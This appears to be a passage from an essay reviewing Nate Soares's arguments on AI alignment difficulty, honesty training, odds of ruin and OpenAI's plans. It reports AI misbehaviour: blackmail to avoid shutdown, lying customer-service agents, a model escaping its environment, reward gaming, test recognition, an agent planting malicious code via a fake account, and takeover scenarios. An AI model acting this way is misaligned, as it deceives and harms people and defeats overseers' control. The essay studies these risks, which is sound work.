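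Byrnes also conceded some points. He called penalising deception "a really crap plan", partly because the system can't tell a penalty for deceiving from a penalty for getting caught. He also thought that if penalties made the thought of deception unpleasant, asking whether a plan is deceptive would be unpleasant too, and the AI might learn not to ask. He would have preferred to use interpretability tools to find the AI's idea of itself and adjust its desires directly, but he had not worked out how.

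Someone else in the thread compared an honest AI to a firm whose staff believe in certain rules. If a manager suggests giving a forbidden job to contractors, so that nobody at the firm breaks a rule, a colleague will object that this is only a way around the rules. An AI might catch its own schemes in the same way. Another reader, trying to speak for Soares, replied that such a check would have to use everything the AI knew and improve as the AI did. Honesty would then have to be one of the AI's real goals, and the reader argued that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal. Both sides agreed that a fixed reflex against deception would probably fail and that a real commitment to honesty might work, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to instil that commitment.

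### Mark Xu's doubts

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, commented on a draft. He thought that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly plan to train it to report faithfully what is going on inside it, as in ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, and not just to penalise deceptive behaviour. He thought a story in which that approach failed would impress them more. He also thought the AI in the draft's story didn't understand the consequences of its own actions, a problem ARC was already aware of.

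Soares replied that Xu was too optimistic about the companies, saying he had met researchers at major labs who seemed to think penalties might be enough. He said that the essay wasn't aimed at ARC, and that solving ARC's problem in the worst case would teach people something about the problem he was describing. But he disagreed with Xu's diagnosis. He thought the AI understands its own workings well enough but doesn't care about reporting them. He argued that training it to report them would run into the same difficulty, because its habit of honest reporting might not keep up as its abilities grew. He accepted that a story about failed reporting would persuade more people, and left it for others to write.

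Xu then asked why the AI would get around its aversion in such an elaborate way when a far more mundane one should have been easier to find. Soares called this a fine question but didn't answer it. The question matters because developers have a good chance of anticipating mundane workarounds and training against them, and Soares's argument depends on the dangerous workarounds being ones that nobody thought of.

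### Karnofsky's safer case

OpenAI had admitted that its plan might be flawed because the weakest AI able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use. Soares thinks this is very likely. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023), which Soares reviewed, summarises a long exchange between him and Karnofsky on the subject.

Karnofsky chose a case he considered safe. Developers train a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 to predict text, until it could in principle do the work of a top alignment researcher. Then they use roughly ten rounds of further training to make it act exactly as a particular researcher, Alice, would. They never push it to be ambitious or to outdo humans. He and Soares agreed that a fully faithful imitation of a decent person should be safe.

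Soares expected a model imitating Alice to learn her problem-solving habits more easily than her values. To predict what she does at the edge of human knowledge, the model has to learn how she makes progress when she has no plan to follow. She removes obstacles, keeps her options open, and asks herself what she is really trying to achieve. These habits help with almost any goal, and human writing is full of them. Her refusal to do terrible things is harder to learn from the same text. Alice doesn't murder strangers for their money, but a selfish person with good judgement wouldn't either, so the model can predict her behaviour without learning which kind of person she is. As in his June 2022 essay, Soares expected that failures would correct the model's problem-solving but not its values.

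Karnofsky thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to rule out obviously terrible actions. He also doubted that good research requires so much reflection and ambition. He could imagine an AI that did excellent alignment research while remaining "dumb in many ways". A later reviewer objected that this relies on the imitation being good enough to be useful but too poor to be dangerous, and that there may be no such middle ground. The reviewer didn't think either side had a decisive case.

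Soares was about 85 percent confident in his view. When Karnofsky asked why, Soares described a sort of game he had played in his head, in which one side proposes a way for the AI to go wrong and the other proposes training data that would have prevented it. He found that the first side kept winning. He correctly guessed that this answer would be frustrating, since nobody else can inspect the games. Karnofsky wrote that he didn't trust Soares to have thought about this as well as Soares believed he had, but that he now considered the problem a plausible reason alignment could turn out to be very hard.

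Karnofsky and Soares discussed what might change their minds. Karnofsky thought that Soares should reconsider if an AI trained with roughly the methods of 2023 became the main contributor to a solid alignment paper while still showing few signs of reflecting on its goals. Soares was less hopeful about getting a clear signal, because he regards much of the alignment work that others call promising as hopeless, so a paper that impressed Karnofsky might not impress him.

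### Evidence from honesty training

The premise that aversions attach to familiar forms of misbehaviour is the easiest to test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, older models whose initial training took place before the blackmail test was published.

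Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turned down temptations very like those in the tests only reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and more data of this kind lowered it to about 1 percent. Training on conversations in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well on the tests, with one twenty-eighth as much text.

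Training on advice also carried over better to separate automated audits, where the resulting model had the best overall score. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs, which also looked nothing like the tests, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

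Soares would predict the poor results from test-like cases. The results from advice count against his view, because they suggest that good behaviour can spread well beyond the training examples when a model also learns the reasons for it. They are also encouraging for Byrnes, although a model can give good reasons without being motivated by them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and took this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted Claude's character.

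These tests don't cover the situation that worries Soares most, in which an AI makes a plan where no step looks bad, even to the AI itself. In each dilemma, the bad option is obvious and the model only has to refuse it.

Other studies have found similar results. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models as customer-service agents whose employer would profit if customers didn't get what they were owed. It counted a false denial only if the model had correctly said beforehand what the customer was owed. Some models rarely lied unless instructed to, while others lied in several kinds of business. Further training for honesty reduced the lying, though both the training and the test involved customer service.

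In *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe training a model on conversations in which an AI lies half the time and then answers truthfully when asked whether it lied. The method helps auditors uncover hidden behaviour, but it also causes the model to make more factual mistakes. Soares's fourth premise is about a different loss of competence, in which the model becomes less able to combine ideas in new ways.

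Lie detectors depend on familiar examples in the same way. In August 2026 Anthropic called earlier results discouraging because detectors often failed on types of lie they had not been built for. It also noted that a model can hide a great deal without saying anything false.

The experiments in *Think Before You Lie* (2026) are more direct evidence against Soares. Models became more honest when they reasoned, and the effect grew with the length of the reasoning. If thinking harder tended to reveal the advantages of deception, they should have become less honest. The paper's explanation is that small disturbances easily change a model's deceptive answers but not its honest ones. Soares could reply that these models had no long-term goal that deception would serve, so thinking longer could not reveal any advantage in it.

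That reply has some support. According to *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, current models oversell their work and claim to be finished before they are, but don't seem to have a lasting disposition to deceive. The essay suggests that general deception may require agency, private information that persists, and successful concealment over time. If so, we can't learn from models without these traits how honesty training would affect a system that had them. Good behaviour in such a system would also be weak evidence of honesty, since, as Smith and Chughtai (2025) note, researchers often argue that a capable enough schemer would behave almost exactly like an honest model.

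Part of this argument could be tested now. Soares thought that even the ChatGPT of late 2022 could probably learn a technique in one field and apply it in another. Researchers could train a model to avoid a certain result in one field, teach it a new method in a second, and see whether it used the method to reach the result anyway. If it did, that would support Soares's argument. He would count it as good news about that method if the model still avoided the result, but he would still worry about methods an AI invents for itself.

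## The odds of ruin and OpenAI's plan

By July 2022 many readers knew that Soares was pessimistic, but several mistakenly thought he was warning of a small chance of an enormous harm. Others thought he was predicting one narrow kind of catastrophe, and couldn't see how he could be so sure of it. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* he answered that survival is the narrow target, and that missing it means ruin. He put the chance of ruin "in our lifetimes" at more than 90 percent. That figure covers only misaligned AI. He left out deliberate misuse because he was fairly optimistic about how people would behave if they had overcome all the other obstacles.

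### What has to go right

Soares sorts the requirements for survival into three groups and gives examples of each:

- The state of the world: there has to be some way of using an early AGI that stops anyone else's from destroying the world. A leading organisation has to know of it and have time to build and align its system. Soares thinks this very likely requires either one organisation with a lead of several years or several that are cautious and don't put much pressure on each other.
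- Technical alignment: the people working on alignment have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They have to do much of this work before they have an AGI to study.
- Conduct inside the organisations: managers have to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under great social and time pressure. The team also has to avoid leaking its technology or splitting into rival groups.

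Soares calls ruin disjunctive because, if survival requires all of these, one failure is enough to cause ruin. He admits that the list is a toy model and that some items can substitute for others. For example, a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team. People might also avoid the alignment problem, perhaps by learning to copy human brains into software before anyone builds AGI.

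Soares himself raises and accepts the objection that multiplying the chances of meeting several requirements can give a misleadingly tiny number, because the requirements are not independent. A world that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the world is competent. A competent world meets each of three requirements with probability 0.8, and an incompetent one with probability 0.05. The chance of survival is then

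0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.051, or about 5.1 percent.

On average, each requirement has a 12.5 percent chance of being met. If the three were independent, the chance of survival would be 0.125³, or about 0.2 percent. Correlation makes survival about 26 times as likely, and nearly all of the chance of survival comes from the competent world. Raising the chance of competence to 50 percent would raise the chance of survival to about 26 percent.

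This is why Soares says humanity's general competence is the one thing he already knows of that could overturn his argument. He writes that listing more problems can't lower his estimate of the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about competence. Strictly, that is true only if a competent world would solve nearly every problem. In the invented example, a competent world still fails almost half the time, and with thirteen requirements instead of three, the overall chance of survival would be about half a percent.

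Soares's 90 percent estimate is as much a judgement about institutions as about AI. His evidence of incompetence is mostly the American response to covid, in which the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He also cites the neglect of the hard bits of alignment. He calls it wishful thinking to expect an early AI accident to make people take the danger seriously, since the pandemic was a warning too.

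### Soares and Carlsmith

Soares had given more explicit numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a response to an April 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the risk by 2070 into three premises, each assuming the ones before it. Soares gave his own probability for each:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, and that make plans and understand how power would help them: 85 percent.
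2. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in harmful ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 95 percent.
3. The harmful systems, once deployed, disempower humanity permanently or on a comparable scale: 95 percent.

Multiplying these figures gives about a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 5 percent. Soares thought 77 percent was a bit low, partly because catastrophe could happen in ways the premises don't cover, such as somebody deploying a dangerous system by accident. Most of his hope came from the possibility that AGI would take longer than he expected. If the first premise is true, his other two figures imply a 90 percent chance of catastrophe.

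Much of their exchange concerns whether dangerous abilities arrive suddenly. Soares argued that an AI that has worked out 90 percent of a design for microscopic machines can't build machines with 90 percent of the effect. Carlsmith answered that the same could be said of aeroplanes, yet the first ones flew only a few hundred feet and later ones gradually flew further. Soares granted that a partial design would let people do many impressive things, but said it wouldn't save 90 percent of the world. That is a good reply about rescue plans, but Soares concedes something about warning, because the rest of the world would need to see impressive partial results in order to prepare.

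### Objections to the estimate

A commenter called titotal complained that the ruin essay assumes an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. The commenter put the probability quite low. An AI might also do things its makers didn't want without causing extinction.

Rob Bensinger replied that human intelligence is a low bar, noting that most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. He pointed to the board game Go, where a professional last beat the best AI only about a year after an AI first beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero then surpassed some 2,500 years of human play after about 72 hours of playing against itself. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also argues that either speed or mathematical ability might be enough for an AGI to outperform people, even if it started with no other advantage.

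Later results support the part about mathematics. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, mentions hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. But a mathematician or Go player can easily find out whether an idea works, while an AI trying to defeat humanity would have opponents who control the power stations. Carlsmith had found it harder to tell takeover stories without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Soares considered such abilities easily sufficient for takeover, so he hardly doubted the missing premise, but it still belonged on the list.

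Another commenter said the essay left out the possibilities of slow progress, a later arrival of AGI, and an early accident followed by a huge effort to avert disaster. This commenter thought the essay was written to explain MIRI's view to people who didn't know it, when informed readers wanted an argument against the alternatives. Bensinger answered that Soares was writing for people who already knew MIRI was pessimistic but didn't understand why it called the risk disjunctive, which explains the essay's narrow scope. Another critic reread the essay and found many statements of what Soares believes but few mechanisms or counterarguments. This criticism is fair, because Soares says why several requirements matter but rarely shows that they are unlikely to be met.

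There is also a dispute about whether to divide the question into stages at all. Soares had warned that estimates like Carlsmith's come out too low because people assign a modest probability to each of many steps and forget how strongly the steps are connected. The same habit can make survival look too unlikely if people divide survival into steps instead. One critic wanted to give some weight to each way of dividing the problem, but leaned towards treating doom as the outcome that needs several steps, since an AI could cause a large catastrophe without causing extinction.

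Neither division is neutral, because an author can always add another step. Soares avoids the crudest version of this mistake by noting that the items on his list are correlated, but that correlation also means the length of the list does little to support the 90 percent. Someone who thinks governments and companies will become competent under pressure can accept every item and still expect to survive.

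### The comments on Altman's draft

OpenAI was one of the organisations whose competence mattered most. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent Soares a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* before OpenAI published it in February 2023. Soares later published his comments passage by passage, usually alongside the draft and final text, though he withheld some of the draft at Altman's request. He often added a "blunter follow-up" because he had hoped for a debate and suspected that his politeness had made large disagreements look small.

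Altman's draft argued that OpenAI should keep releasing weaker systems and learning from them, to "avoid" a situation in which humanity has one shot to get AGI right. Soares replied that this would not help with the one-shot problems he expected. He also thought it looked like a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. In the final text, "avoid" became "minimize", which allows that some one-shot problems may remain. OpenAI kept the policy unchanged, along with its statement that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one. Soares didn't expect gradual releases to smooth out the sharp changes he predicted.

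They also disagreed about who should have access to AGI. The draft called for its benefits, access and governance to be "widely and fairly shared". Soares fully endorsed sharing the benefits, but he thought an early AGI could give its owner a decisive advantage over the world, and compared equal access to "a nuclear bomb in every household". He wanted wide access only after the immediate danger had passed. Altman didn't change the sentence. Under Soares's approach, somebody would have to hold that advantage in the meantime, which is awkward because he opposed letting a small group rule the world and was also doubtful about governing AGI by committee.

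OpenAI wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. Soares agreed that the two are connected, but he thought that if capabilities stopped advancing, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to do on existing systems. If capabilities kept their lead, he thought, "we die". The published version added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. This was the change closest to his argument, though OpenAI didn't say how to measure the ratio.

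Soares praised much of the draft. He wrote "hooray" beside the promise to operate as if the risks were existential. He also liked the cap on investors' returns and a clause in OpenAI's charter about assisting another AGI project instead of racing it. But he doubted that the company had internalized what it had written, and in a follow-up he said OpenAI was "on track to get everyone killed".

### The case for gradual release

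OpenAI's argument for releasing weaker systems first has merit even if Soares is right about AGI. People can't write sensible rules for a technology they have never used, and early releases let them find mistakes while the stakes are fairly low and give workers and governments time to adapt. One reader was encouraged that Altman had sought criticism. OpenAI had promised to change its plans if deployment became too risky, and this reader took that to mean it would stop when necessary. Soares had found the promise too vague to understand. Another reader was frightened by how relaxed Altman seemed.

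The blogger Scott Alexander critiqued the plan in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He compared it to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. His main complaint was that OpenAI was using up the time available for alignment research. He argued that if OpenAI wanted society to adapt, it would release one system, then wait for people to adjust and researchers to learn what they could before releasing another. Instead it released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

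Alexander also guessed at better arguments that OpenAI might have in mind:

- A careful company could build a lead now and spend it on safety later, when researchers have more dangerous systems to study.
- Using up the easy algorithmic improvements early might leave progress dependent on expensive computers, which would make a sudden jump less likely.
- Faster progress now might bring a frightening but survivable accident years before the real danger, leaving time to respond.

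He doubted all three. Rivals had quickly caught up with OpenAI's earlier advances, and alignment researchers told him they already had plenty to study. The plan also depended on companies and governments behaving well later. This objection is close to Soares's worry about competence, but it doesn't require a sharp left turn. Under Akash's link to the critique, one reader added that ChatGPT had given investors and governments a compelling reason to invest heavily in AI, and cited a Chinese professor urging an all-out national effort.

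### What became of the commitments

In October 2025, OpenAI abandoned the cap on investors' returns that Soares had praised. It turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, in which investors hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept control of the new company.

The restructuring left in place the charter clause that commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The clause doesn't specify who decides whether a rival qualifies, a question Alexander had raised. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman told staff in September 2026 about a different arrangement for slowing down, a possible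 voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs.

The promise to change course has fared better. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. Another reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The following month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

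OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Models must pass one review before staff can use them and another before release.

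These pauses count against the bleakest reading of OpenAI's 2023 plan, and somewhat against Soares's expectation that warnings would be wasted. The company had several chances to notice a problem and respond. But the problems came from models it had not yet released, so gradual release gave society no practice with them. The pauses also don't test Soares's one-shot claim, which concerns an AI capable enough to prevent such a correction.

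OpenAI had also written in 2023 that companies should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. Alexander guessed that this referred to ARC Evals, which later became the independent evaluator METR. In a METR review of a report by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing from it.

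This supports Soares's concern about the ratio of safety to capability, since a safety argument that depends on weak abilities stops holding as the abilities grow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also judged the danger from automated AI research low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

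### From alignment plans to a halt

In his July 2022 survey, Soares dismissed global coordination as a way of avoiding the technical problem, and the ruin essay treated governments mainly as a possible obstacle. But in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky call on governments to agree to an international halt to the development of more capable AI and to gather advanced chips in places that the participating countries can monitor.

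Soares had not become more hopeful about alignment. A halt would give researchers time and would matter even if no company could be trusted with AGI, so it would replace many requirements on his list with one very demanding political one. A halt also depends on the competence he had doubted. His model still gives a reason to try, because better general competence would raise the chance of meeting every requirement at once.

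Some companies have moved partly in this direction. OpenAI now says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed levels of capability, because a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. The proposal doesn't fix those levels, so Alexander's earlier objection to promises without clear triggers could also apply here.

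### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who had disputed Soares's survey in 2022, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

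He told an interviewer that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports a figure near 50 percent over three years if the labs take no proactive steps. These numbers can't be compared directly with Soares's, because his cover a lifetime and refer to ruin.

Christiano's reasons also differ, and none of them depends on a sharp left turn. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His example was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project, then used a fake account to persuade the maintainer to accept it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) also reports his concern that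 models can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

He also wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin reports his estimate that this would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. If a lab slowed down for safety after an adversary had stolen its methods, the adversary could race ahead.

Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano hopes AI systems will find a solution as they speed up AI research. Soares had objected to a sentence expressing the same hope in Altman's draft, writing that this basically doesn't work unless the early systems are already very aligned. Altman deleted the sentence.
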